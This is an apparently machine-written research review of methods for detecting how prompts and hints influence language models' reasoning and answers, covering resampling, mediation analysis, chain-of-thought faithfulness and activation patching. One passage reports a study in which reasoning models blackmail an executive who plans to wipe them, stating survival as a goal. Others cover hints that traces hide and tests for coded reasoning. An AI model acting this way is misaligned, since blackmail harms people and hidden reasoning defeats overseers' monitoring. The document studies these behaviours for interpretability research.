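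These gaps show that models mix the two sources even when told not to, but they don't establish that models rely on the passage more when it agrees with memory. Suppose a model answers from the passage 70% of the time and from memory 30%, whatever the passage says. Told to use only the passage, it would score 70% when the sources conflict and 100% when they agree, because its answers from memory would then match the passage.

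In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models between 2 and 50 simple facts from a Wikipedia article and asked them to describe its topic. With 30 or more facts, about two thirds of the statements in the responses followed from the supplied facts. The researchers call these statements contextual knowledge and the rest parametric knowledge. But the models had probably seen the articles in training, so a statement that matches the context could have come from either source. Two thirds is therefore closer to an upper limit on how much came from the context.

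The context clearly did affect what the models wrote, though. They stated many facts from memory when the prompt contained none, but far fewer when it supplied even a few. When the prompt listed many facts, the responses mostly used those from the beginning of the list. A passage can therefore change which true statements a model makes, even if the model could have produced all of them from memory. A test that checks the origin of each statement separately would miss this kind of influence.

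### Teaching a model the passage first

For most models, nobody outside the company that built them knows exactly what was in the training data. Trinh and colleagues avoided this problem by training models further on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then wrote 1,987 questions with six supporting passages each, three based on the training documents and three on documents they had left out. For questions that only the further-trained model could answer unaided, they asked whether they could use attribution scores to distinguish the two kinds of passage.

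The scores could not show whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. All four methods stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best result was 52%. However, training generally lowered the scores from the three methods that measure how the response's probability changes when text is removed. Scores from TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal states, changed only slightly.

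However, the labels in this experiment record whether the model had trained on a passage, not whether it used the passage to answer. A model can use a familiar document in its prompt or ignore an unfamiliar one, so even a method that measured use perfectly might score badly. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) face the same limitation in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They compared models' internal states with and without a passage. The difference often let them distinguish Wikipedia text from before March 2017, which they presumed the models had trained on, from text dated after February 2018, which they presumed was new to the models. Models released years later may have trained on both. They say the comparison doesn't show which source produced any particular answer.

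### Copying and recall inside the network

If copying from a passage and recalling from memory use different routes through the network, researchers might be able to see which one was active. Causal tracing is one way to look for such routes. It copies an internal state from one run into another and measures how the output changes.

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, traced ATLAS, a model whose developers trained it together with a search component. They kept only facts that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a passage, so every original case was an agreeing case. Then they swapped the answer in the passage for a false one. Asked for the capital of Sweden, ATLAS gave these answers:

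| Passage | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In 1634, Stockholm became the official capital of Sweden. | Stockholm | 84% |
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden. | Milan | 95% |
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy. | Stockholm | 64% |
| Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634. | Milan | 98% |
| Milan became well-known since 1634. | Stockholm | 67% |

ATLAS seems to check whether the passage is relevant and then copy a suitable name from it. The check is crude, since a sentence that mentions Sweden but not capitals was enough to make ATLAS answer "Milan".

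The tracing results fit this account. When Farahani and Johansson inserted states from the run with the false passage into the run with the true one, the states at the answer's own tokens had by far the largest effect. In a second experiment, they added noise to the passage's subject (such as "Sweden") or to the words that relate it to the answer. Restoring the early-layer states at those words moved the model back toward copying.

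The best argument for trusting a substitution test is that the subject and the relation are the same in the original passage and the edited one. If those words alone determine whether a model copies, it will copy from both passages or from neither, so its behaviour when the passage contradicts its memory shows what it did when the two agreed. The argument fails if the model also compares the passage's answer with its memory, as Qwen2.5-14B must have done when it objected to a false date. Farahani and Johansson caution that models without ATLAS's special training may judge relevance differently.

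*Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) examines 1,209 known facts, using passages written by GPT-4 that did not conflict with the models' memory. In earlier work on recall, the model's state at the last word of the question's subject had a large effect on the answer. Adding a passage reduced this effect about tenfold in LLaMA-2 and 35-fold in Phi-2, both small models. Blocking the final token from attending to the subject lowered the answer's probability by 20 to 25% without a passage and by less than 5% with one. The researchers conclude that the models took a "shortcut" through the passage and made little use of memory.

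The drop in these effects is weaker evidence than it appears. Causal tracing corrupts part of the input, then measures how much of the answer's probability returns when one state is restored. In a hypothetical example without a passage, corruption might cut the probability from 90% to 10%, leaving 80 points to recover. With a passage that contains the answer, the probability might fall only from 95% to 87%, leaving 8 points. The measured effect would then shrink tenfold even if the memory route worked as before. Blocking attention has the same weakness, because the passage can make up for whatever the block removes.

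Ghosh and colleagues also measured how much other tokens contributed to the final token through attention, which doesn't require disrupting the model's computation. The subject's contribution fell by a factor of about 1.6 in LLaMA-2 and 7 in Phi-2, while the answer's tokens in the passage contributed much more than the subject. This supports a shift toward copying, although a much smaller one in LLaMA-2 than the tracing result suggests. Attention also shows only where a token drew information from, and the answer may not depend on all of that information.

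Other researchers have looked for attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that specialise in context or in memory. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which such heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changed slightly. Researchers who identify a "memory head" using false passages therefore can't assume that it does the same job when the passage is true. They would have to test it again in runs where the passage and memory agree, but changing any head may barely affect the output in those runs.

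## Did the context change the reasoning on the way to the same answer?

A reasoning trace records much more than a single answer letter. In the running example, the model might work through all four options without the suggestion and go straight to B with it. But comparing one trace of each kind can't show that the suggestion caused the difference, because the model writes a different trace on every run, and two traces written without the suggestion may differ just as much. Researchers therefore study what a model tends to write over many runs, and how often each kind of sentence leads to each answer.

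### Resampling from a point in the trace

To resample, an experimenter cuts a reasoning trace at some point, lets the model continue from there many times, and records the answers. Comparing the answers from cuts just before and just after a sentence shows how much that sentence changed the distribution of answers.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard maths problems. For each sentence *S*ᵢ, they drew 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence *T*ᵢ in its place. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so fully analysing a trace of that length takes more than 14,000 continuations.

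Sometimes the new sentence means the same as the old one, and the comparison then shows nothing about the old one. Bogdan and colleagues discard these cases by converting each sentence to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and keeping only replacements whose similarity to the original falls below the median. The counterfactual importance of a sentence is then

importance(*S*ᵢ) = KL( *p*(*A*′ | *T*ᵢ ≉ *S*ᵢ) ‖ *p*(*A*) )

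where *A* is the final answer with *S*ᵢ in place, *A*′ is the answer after the replacement, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored highest. An older measure, which interrupts the trace and demands an answer at once, gave the highest scores to calculations. But if a necessary calculation always comes late, forced answers stay poor until then, and the plan that led to the calculation gets no credit.

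Neither measure suits a model that is already nearly certain. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, note that such a model rarely writes a sentence with a different meaning, which leaves few samples to estimate from. Their alternative, advantage, is the change in the chance of reaching the trace's own final answer. Unlike KL divergence, it shows whether that chance rose or fell, but near 100% there is almost no change to measure. Bogdan and colleagues left out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations agreed, and a model that picks B 96 to 99% of the time starts close to that limit.

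Another formula in *Thought Anchors* is more useful here because the answer doesn't have to move. It measures how much a sentence changes the chance that some later sentence *F* appears:

importance(*S*ᵢ → *F*) = *P*(*F* appears | *S*ᵢ kept) − *P*(*F* appears | *T*ᵢ ≉ *S*ᵢ)

The same question applies to a piece of context. If *F* is "let me check option D", we can compare how often the model writes it with and without the user's suggestion of B.

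### When a removed idea comes back

Models often return to an idea after an experimenter has removed it. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "the date rules out option D", and the model answers B 95% of the time with the sentence in place. When the sentence is removed, 90 of 100 continuations make the same point a few lines later and still reach B 95% of the time. The other ten never make the point and reach B only 45% of the time. The overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the original sentence seems to add only five points, because a later sentence usually serves as a backup. Losing the idea altogether goes with a drop of 50 points.

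Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by removing the idea repeatedly. They resample from the sentence, look for the closest match in the new text, and if the match is close enough, resample again from there. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives. They then compute importance only from continuations in which the idea never returns:

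importance⁺⁺(*S*ᵢ) = KL( *p*(*A*′ | *T*ⱼ ≉ *S*ᵢ for every *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ *p*(*A*) )

They tried it on a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. They studied traces that ended in blackmail, using four reasoning models. All kinds of sentence had roughly equal importance under the simpler measure. Under the stricter one, sentences about planning mattered more, while sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect (0.001 to 0.003 nats) and disappeared after one to four rounds. A model can therefore state a reason that has little effect on what it does next.

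The stricter measure relies on continuations in which an idea never returns, and this selected group may be unusual in other ways. In the made-up example, the ten traces that never rule out option D may come from runs that had already gone wrong for some other reason, in which case the effect of the idea itself is less than 50 points.

### Moving a hinted trace to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to ask how a hint changes an answer when the trace never mentions it. They gave a small DeepSeek R1 model questions from MMLU, sometimes with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They ran each question 100 times with the remark and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions where the remark raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than ten points. For each question, they picked by hand one trace that reached the hinted answer without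 mentioning the professor. The procedure, which they call transplant resampling, then goes as follows:

1. Cut the hinted trace after its first sentence.
2. Put that sentence at the start of the model's reasoning in a new prompt, which contains the question but not the hint.
3. Let the model continue 100 times and record how often it gives the hinted answer.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace.

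As Macar and colleagues transplanted more of the trace into a new prompt, the rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually and rarely jumped at a single sentence. Because the new prompt has no hint, the text of the trace must be pushing the model toward that answer. They call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, a hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the biases accumulate. In their full set of traces, the word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint.

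The rising curves are weaker evidence than the change in wording, because the researchers had chosen only traces that ended in the hinted answer. If one cuts any trace that ends in X at later and later points, the continuations will reach X more and more often, with or without a hint. A gradual rise is also common without hints. On unhinted maths problems, Du and colleagues found that a small reasoning model approached its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. Isolating the hint's contribution would also require transplanting unhinted traces that reached the same answer.

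That control matters more in an agreeing case, where nearly all traces end in B with or without the suggestion. Both sets of curves would start near the top and stay there. The filter would also have excluded such questions, since a model that already picks B 96% of the time cannot gain ten percentage points.

### Comparing traces that end in the same answer

When the answer doesn't change, an experimenter has to compare the reasoning traces themselves. They can collect a few hundred traces with the suggestion and a few hundred without it, then measure features chosen in advance. These might include the number of sentences, how many of the other options the model considers, how often it checks a step or backtracks, and which facts it recalls.

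The difference has to exceed the ordinary variation between runs. Repeatedly splitting the unhinted traces at random into two groups shows how large a gap arises by chance. A third set of traces should come from prompts with a placebo such as "I just looked at B", since any extra sentence gives the model something more to write about. If twenty features are tested, each with a 5% risk of false alarm, one will look significant on average even if the suggestion does nothing.

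Detecting an effect can take fewer runs with traces than with answers. Suppose the suggestion reduces the share of traces that examine option D from 50% to 35%. By the formula used earlier for answer rates, detecting this takes about 170 traces per condition, compared with 420 runs to tell a 96% answer rate from 99%. Keeping only the traces that end in B makes little difference when the rates are this high. When the suggestion changes the answer more often, this filter can select different kinds of traces in each condition and so create a gap in how often they examine D.

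Macar and colleagues used this kind of comparison on job applications. They gave Qwen3-8B the same résumés under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities, and drew 500 traces for each combination. For each résumé, they sorted the sentences into 32 groups by meaning and counted how often each group appeared under each name. The differences in how often remarks appeared for Black women and white men correlated modestly (0.25) with the remarks' effects on the decision. On average, the presence or absence of these remarks accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. Models almost never mention gender or ethnicity in such traces. The study used résumés on which the model wavered, with about 46% of answers in favour of an interview, but the counting would work just as well where the decision never changed.

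Du and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on agreeing cases. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge 100 online posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, all with a strong consensus that they had. A second version of each prompt added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. They drew one trace per prompt, then 50 continuations from each sentence, and called a step consequential if it lastingly changed the chance of the trace's final answer by more than ten percentage points. They looked for lasting shifts because testing each step separately gave many false alarms. On their maths data, only 10 to 36% of the steps flagged by separate testing were flagged again in a second set of continuations, compared with 97 to 99% under the method they adopted.

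A consequential step appeared in 58% of traces without the expert's opinion and only 15% of traces with it. The model switched to the expert's verdict on 58 posts and had already agreed with it on 37. The expert's opinion sharply reduced the number of consequential steps even in those 37 cases, where the verdict stayed the same. In the five cases where the model resisted, the traces with and without the opinion looked alike, but five is too few to conclude much.

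A removal test would have found nothing in the 37 agreeing cases, so this is a real gain, but it is less clear what the result shows about the reasoning. Once a model is nearly certain from the outset, no step can add ten points, whatever it contains. In the running example, where the model starts at 96%, the ten-point threshold would miss almost everything. The expert's opinion may therefore have raised the starting probability while the model wrote much the same arguments. Comparing the content of the traces would help settle whether the arguments changed. The labels also rest on single runs of a model that was often undecided, and there was no control with an expert who took no side.

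### Direct and indirect effects

A context can also change the reasoning without changing the answer because it has opposing effects on the answer. Statisticians study such cases with mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator, and a part that doesn't. Here the cause is the suggestion and the mediator is the reasoning trace.

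Suppose a model picks C 15% of the time on a hard question and usually answers B. The user writes "I think it's C". With the trace held fixed, the suggestion makes C ten points more likely. But it also leads the model to write a rebuttal of C, which makes C ten points less likely. An experimenter can see this by combining each version of the prompt with each kind of trace and measuring the average probability of C:

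| | Trace written without the suggestion | Trace written with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the suggestion** | 15% | 5% |
| **Prompt with the suggestion** | 25% | 15% |

If *p*(prompt, trace) is the probability in each cell, then

total effect = *p*(with, with) − *p*(without, without) = 15 − 15 = 0

direct effect = *p*(with, without) − *p*(without, without) = 25 − 15 = +10

indirect effect = *p*(without, with) − *p*(without, without) = 5 − 15 = −10

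A removal test measures only the total effect. Here the two effects cancel, as in the example of the hiker and the boulder, so the test would detect nothing even with more runs or exact probabilities.

The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. If the rebuttal were less effective while the user's remark was still in view, the bottom right cell might be 20%. The total effect would then be +5, although the direct and indirect effects would still be +10 and −10. The review *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) gives definitions that do add up, because they measure the direct effect with the mediator at the level it has under the treatment. In the table, that means using the traces written with the suggestion. The direct effect is then 20 − 5 = +15, and adding the indirect effect of −10 gives +5.

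*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which take a series of actions. It estimates the direct effect of one action by changing that action and holding all later ones as they were in the real run. It then subtracts the direct effect from the total to get the indirect effect. When the total is zero, the indirect effect is equal and opposite to the direct one, so a clear direct effect is enough to reveal the cancellation. But the two effects add up to the total by construction, and the paper warns that this is no evidence that either estimate is right.

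The experimenter has to cut each trace off before it states an answer, because a closing line like "so the answer is B" nearly fixes the letter and leaves the direct route little to influence. Moving traces between prompts also works best when they don't mention the context. A trace that rebuts the user's suggestion tends to refer to it, and "the user thinks it's C" makes little sense in a prompt where the user said nothing.

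### Mediation by hints the trace never mentions

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava measured the direct and indirect effects of three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, metadata that contained the answer, and a pattern of black squares marking an option. They kept questions where the hint switched the model's answer and the trace didn't mention the hint, then recorded the probability of the hinted answer under different combinations of prompt and trace.

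With the professor's hint, putting the hinted trace into the unhinted prompt made the hinted answer significantly more likely in all three small models and on all three data sets. The direct effect and the indirect effect, through the trace, were often similar in size. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata and the indirect effect for black squares, which Zaman and Srivastava attribute to how openly each hint gives the answer away. The traces also made the other options less likely, and in some cases this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. A trace that doesn't mention the hint can therefore still carry part of its effect.

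One larger model, Qwen3-32B, behaved differently. When the metadata contained the answer, the model's traces made that answer less likely on both data sets tested, while the model as a whole moved toward it. The direct and indirect effects had opposite signs, as in the table. The direct effect had to be the stronger one in these cases because the experiment included only questions where the model switched. If the trace had outweighed the direct effect, the answer would have stayed the same and the experiment would have excluded the question. Nobody knows how often that happens, but an experiment could measure it by computing the same four cells for the agreeing and resisting cases.

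Such an experiment should report both log-odds and probabilities, for the same reasons as in fixed-text scoring. It should also measure the effect on each question, since positive effects on some questions and negative effects on others can average to nearly zero.

### Was the answer settled before the reasoning began?

All of this assumes that the trace affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested that assumption in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting traces short before asking for an answer, inserting mistakes into them, and paraphrasing them. Models often gave the same answer from a shortened trace.

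The researchers used the paraphrasing test to check whether the exact wording of a trace carried hidden information. If a trace contained a coded message, rewording its first half would destroy part of the message and the model would have to start again, so the share of unchanged answers should stay flat or fall as more of the trace was reworded. On most tasks, the share rose smoothly instead. The same test could show whether a hint influences a trace through its facts and arguments or through its phrasing. If a transplanted trace still pushes the model toward the hinted answer after rewording, the push comes from the facts and arguments.

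*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) used shortened and corrupted traces to compare styles of reasoning. Models changed their answers much more often after corruption when they had split the question into smaller ones, which the paper interprets as a sign that they relied more on the reasoning. This is the but-for test applied to the trace, and it has the same limitation as before. A changed answer shows that the trace mattered, but an unchanged answer doesn't rule that out, because the model may have redone the damaged step.

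Later studies tracked the answer through the trace. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) recorded how the predicted answer changed as the model wrote, and how many tokens it produced after the last change. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the point where an answer formed internally with the point where the text stated it, in nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The two points often differed, most commonly because the model kept reasoning after the answer had formed. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), text written after the answer had formed had little or no effect on the final answer, although the model often questioned or rechecked its result there. A count of the checks in a trace therefore includes some that have little or no effect on the answer.

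Question difficulty strongly affects how much the answer depends on the reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), models forced to answer early on MMLU often gave the same answer they reached after full reasoning, but on the harder GPQA Diamond questions the answer tended to emerge as the reasoning progressed. Cases where the answer is the same with and without the context are probably most common on easy questions, where the answer depends least on the trace.

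An answer can be "settled" because the model will reliably reach it or because the model already has it, and the two need different tests. Du and colleagues tested the first by measuring the chance that the model would eventually reach the correct answer when free to finish its reasoning. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was more likely than not to get there from every point in 61% of traces, compared with 24% with the mode off. They conclude that these problems were effectively solved before the response began. But someone who reliably gets long multiplication right still has to do the multiplication. Du and colleagues make a similar point about a logical expression, where a step can be necessary and yet have zero advantage because the model always carries it out. Testing whether the model already has the answer requires interrupting its reasoning and asking for the answer at that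 point.

Forced answers could reveal an influence that the final answers hide. Suppose an experimenter interrupts many traces in the running example and gets these made-up rates of B:

| Point of interruption | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first sentence | 55% | 97% |
| Halfway | 80% | 98% |
| At the end | 96% | 99% |

The final rates are almost the same with and without the suggestion, but the model was confident in B immediately when it had the suggestion and otherwise became confident only through its reasoning. The suggestion replaced the reasoning as the source of the model's confidence, which would also explain why Du and colleagues found so few consequential steps after the expert had spoken. The control is a placebo that mentions B, to check that the letter alone doesn't produce the early confidence.

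If both columns started above 95%, the trace would have had little effect on the answer in either condition. The suggestion might still change the model's written explanation, but it would not change how the model reached the answer, so the change would matter only to someone who relies on the stated reasons.

### Would the model have written that?

Several of these tests insert text that the model didn't write into a trace, or cut the trace off early. The objection is that the model's reaction to such an edit may be weak evidence of how it normally reasons.

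Macar and colleagues tested this in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or proposed alternatives. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from a different trace by the same model. For comparison, they resampled from the same point until the model produced a sentence with the desired meaning. The inserted sentences changed the outcome little, while the resampled ones had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. In the blackmail traces, the model continued as if the sentence were not there after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones. An experimenter who used only handwritten sentences would have concluded that these thoughts hardly affect the outcome.

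Foreign text can also have a very large effect. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a handwritten sentence into the trace giving a reason to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. Such choices appeared in over 99% of ordinary lists, and the inserted sentences reduced that by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason given. The difference from *Thought Branches* is probably due to the content of the inserted text, since "I must avoid Einstein" is an instruction and "But I'm not sure" is easy to ignore. Both results show that editing a trace measures how a model responds to that particular edit, which can be more or less than the effect of its own thoughts.

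Transplanted traces are less exposed to the objection because the same model wrote them, but it wrote them with the hint in its context. Fixed-text scoring can test whether this matters by comparing the probability the model assigns to the transplanted sentences with and without the hint. If the sentences are nearly as probable without it, the model could have written them anyway. If they become very improbable, the transplant resembles a handwritten edit. The safest comparison uses no edits. The experimenter collects unhinted traces, selects those that contain the kind of sentence the hint encourages, and checks which answers they reach. This requires many runs when such sentences are rare, and traces that contain them may also differ from the rest in other ways.

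### Must the influence show in the trace?

A careful comparison may find no difference between traces written with and without the context. Whether this counts against an influence depends on how much work it takes to use the context. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, tested this with 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some clues stated the answer, while others hid it in a sum or a puzzle that the model couldn't solve without writing out its reasoning. The questions were maths problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer meant that it had used the clue.

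When a clue required written reasoning, models almost always wrote it out. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither worked through the clue nor mentioned it. Models often did not mention simple clues, but another model that saw the question and response without the clue still identified 99% of the runs that had used one. It also correctly judged that about 96% of the runs without any clue had not used one.

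These figures don't apply to agreeing cases. METR's detector had to distinguish a model that used a clue on a problem it couldn't solve from a model that solved a problem unaided. Traces of the first kind typically lack a sound derivation, which makes them detectable. In an agreeing case, which METR didn't test, the model can solve the problem and also has the clue, so its trace may contain a complete and correct derivation whether or not the clue influenced it.

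If the model uses a long report whose implications it has to work out, the trace should therefore show signs of this, and finding none is good evidence that the model didn't use the report. A short hint such as "I think it's B" needs no working out, so the model can use it in a single pass through the network, and the trace may look exactly as it would have without the hint.

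## What can activation patching and attribution show when the output barely moves?

Activations can provide evidence that a hint influenced the model even when the reasoning trace shows no sign of it. Anyone with the model's parameters can record the activations during a run and overwrite some of them partway through to see what changes.

### Copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching copies internal states from one run of a model into another. Causal tracing, which researchers used to separate copying from recall, is one version of it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

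1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris".
4. Repeat for other activations.

The chosen activation can be the output of an attention head or of an MLP layer, which processes the information at each token. It can also be the residual stream, the running total at each token to which every head and MLP layer adds its output.

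Patching can only find parts of the network that treat the two prompts differently. Both prompts above are English sentences about where a landmark is, so patching between them finds the parts that deal with the specific landmark and misses the parts that deal with English. In the running example, the other prompt could leave out "I think it's B", but the placebo "I just looked at B" is better because it still mentions B. If the placebo has the same number of tokens as the suggestion, every activation also has an obvious counterpart in the other run.

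The direction of the patch also matters. Noising copies a state from the run without the suggestion into the run with it. If the extra support for B disappears, the state was necessary for it. Denoising copies the other way and tests whether the state is sufficient to produce that support. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give very different results. For example, when an output needs two inputs together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does nothing. When either input is enough, corrupting only one does nothing, but restoring either one brings the output back.

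In an agreeing case, where the suggestion and the model's memory might each be enough for B, denoising is useful only if the starting run lacks both sources, as the corrupted run does in the either-input example. If the run leaves out only the suggestion, the model still produces B from memory, so inserting the suggestion's states adds almost nothing. A suitable starting run could omit the suggestion and replace the subject of the question with an invented name. If inserting the suggestion's states then produces B, they can do so alone, but this doesn't show that they did so in the original run.

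### A score that divides by almost nothing

Researchers often report a patch as a recovery score, the share of the gap between the two runs that it closes:

recovery = (*m*_patched − *m*_without) / (*m*_with − *m*_without)

Here *m* is the chosen measure, taken in the patched run, the run without the suggestion and the run with it. It is usually a difference between two logits, the raw scores the network computes for tokens before converting them to probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports only the numerator. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that rate texts, divides by the original gap, so a score of 1 means the patch completely removed the model's preference.

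In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the normalised score on small versions of DeepSeek R1. They paired questions with different answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides, so the gap they divided by was always large. Copying the state at the token where the reasoning stated the answer moved the score by up to about 0.5, halfway to the other answer.

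In an agreeing case, the gap between the final answers is zero, but the probabilities can still differ. In the running example, they differ by three percentage points, or 1.42 nats in log-odds. A patch that closes half of the log-odds gap raises the probability of B from 96% to 98%, which is two thirds of the probability gap. The choice of scale therefore changes the score, but the score remains usable.

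The score becomes useless when the gap is small compared with the effect of an arbitrary patch. If the suggestion moves the log-odds by only 0.05 nats, and copying states at random tokens moves them by 0.1 in either direction, random patches score 200% or −200%. The score also fails when two large effects cancel, as in the earlier mediation example, where the suggestion of C also provoked a rebuttal of C. Patching either route would move the probability by ten points, but the gap in the denominator would be zero. Reporting the raw shift next to the shifts from random patches of the same size is safer.

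Researchers can also measure something other than the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest KL divergence for comparing full output distributions, and also mention internal quantities, such as one head's attention to a particular word or a particular neuron's activation. An earlier analysis of how a small model continues numbered lists kept only parts with a clear effect on the output, so it found an internal feature for "the next item" but nothing that fed into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead, and found earlier parts of the model that detect numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

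In the running example, the target could be a state near the end of the prompt that encodes the user's preference. If patching the suggestion changes that state, the suggestion influenced it. The experimenter would still need to patch the state to find out whether it affects later computation.

### Why gradients vanish near certainty

Patching requires a separate run for every activation tested, and a long prompt has many. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of every patch from gradients, which takes less computation. Each gradient measures how fast the output would change if one activation changed slightly, and a single backward pass computes all of them. Multiplying each gradient by the difference in that activation between the two runs gives the estimate.

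The estimate is poor when the output is saturated, meaning so close to its limit that a further push hardly moves it. The slope of a probability *p* with respect to its log-odds is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *p* is 99%. The same push toward B therefore gets a gradient about 25 times smaller in a confident model. Taking the gradient of the log-odds instead removes this part of the problem.

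Saturation inside the network is harder to avoid. Let *s* be the strength of the suggestion and *k* the strength of the model's knowledge, both between 0 and 1, and suppose that the support for B is

*f* = *s* + *k* − *sk*

This is 1 whenever either source is at full strength. The slope with respect to *s* is 1 − *k*, which is zero when the model's knowledge of the answer is at full strength. Likewise, the slope with respect to *k* is zero when the suggestion is at full strength. When *s* and *k* are both 1, a gradient assigns zero to both sources, just as leave-one-out assigns zero to duplicate passages.

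Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, average the slope along a path from a baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

The scores add up to the total difference *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). If the baseline has neither source, both rise together from 0 to 1, the slope falls steadily from 1 to 0, and each source gets one half, as it would under the Shapley value. But if the baseline leaves out only the suggestion, *k* stays at 1 along the entire path, so the slope is zero and the suggestion scores zero. Averaging over a path helps with an agreeing case only if the path begins at a point where the model doesn't already have the answer, or if *f* measures something other than the answer.

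### Following a suggestion through a fixed response

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) measured how a suggestion affected every token of a response. They used Scruples, a collection of personal anecdotes with community verdicts on whether the author was in the wrong. In one version of each prompt, the user remarked that the author seemed to be in the wrong but asked what the model thought. The other version had no remark.

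Im and colleagues tested two small open models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and a DeepSeek R1 model with 8 billion parameters. The remark lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 72.3% to 62.5%. The researchers searched 500 responses from each model for words such as "user" and "suggested", then read the matches. Gemma openly acknowledged the remark in at least 4 responses and DeepSeek in at least 113. The search could have missed responses that referred to the remark in other words.

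To find out where the remark had its effect, they proceeded as follows:

1. Generate one response with the remark and one without it.
2. Score each response under both prompts, as in fixed-text scoring, and record the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position.
3. Train a small extra network, the edit module, to add a correction to the residual stream at every token in a middle layer. The corrections should make the model predict the response under one prompt as it would under the other. The module learns both to imitate adding the remark and to imitate removing it.
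4. Use integrated gradients to divide the improvement among the corrections at individual tokens.
5. Delete single corrections and measure how much worse the predictions become.
6. Return to the original model, without the module, and patch real activations at the places that the scores pointed to.

Their recovery score is 1 − *L*/*D*, where *D* is the average divergence between the two prompts and *L* is what remains after the edit. *D* can be well above zero even if the final answer is the same, because the remark may change the probability of any word leading up to it. Averaging before dividing keeps a few responses with tiny divergences from dominating the result.

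For DeepSeek, the module recovered 47.8% of the divergence. Im and colleagues also trained a module to reproduce the other run's activations instead of its predictions. This second module matched the activations better but recovered only 20.4% of the divergence. The equivalent module for Gemma could make the predictions worse than no edit. Similar internal states can therefore have different effects, which is a reason for caution when an internal state is the only measure.

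### How far to trust the attribution scores

The attribution scores predicted the damage from deletion fairly well. In each response, Im and colleagues deleted the five corrections with the largest scores and five random ones, then compared the scores with the damage. The median rank correlation was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. The size of a correction alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the scores were better predictors than size, though by less for DeepSeek.

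Choosing five extreme cases and five ordinary ones makes a high correlation easier to get. Including every token in a few responses gave a lower correlation, probably because most tokens score close to zero and noise determines their order. Relevance patching, an attribution method that takes less compute, reached correlations of only 0.18 and 0.16 on the original comparison. Integrated gradients seem accurate enough for choosing where to patch, but not for ranking all the tokens in a response.

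Many of the highest scores fell on tokens with little meaning of their own. In Gemma's responses, 29.5% of the four-space indents were among the top 5% of tokens by score, and line breaks and asterisks also scored high. The other large group of high-scoring tokens was words from the question, such as "wrong" and "author". The question came after the remark in the prompt, so its tokens could already carry information about the remark. Words that seem central to the reasoning, such as "Analyze", were not among the tokens that most often scored high.

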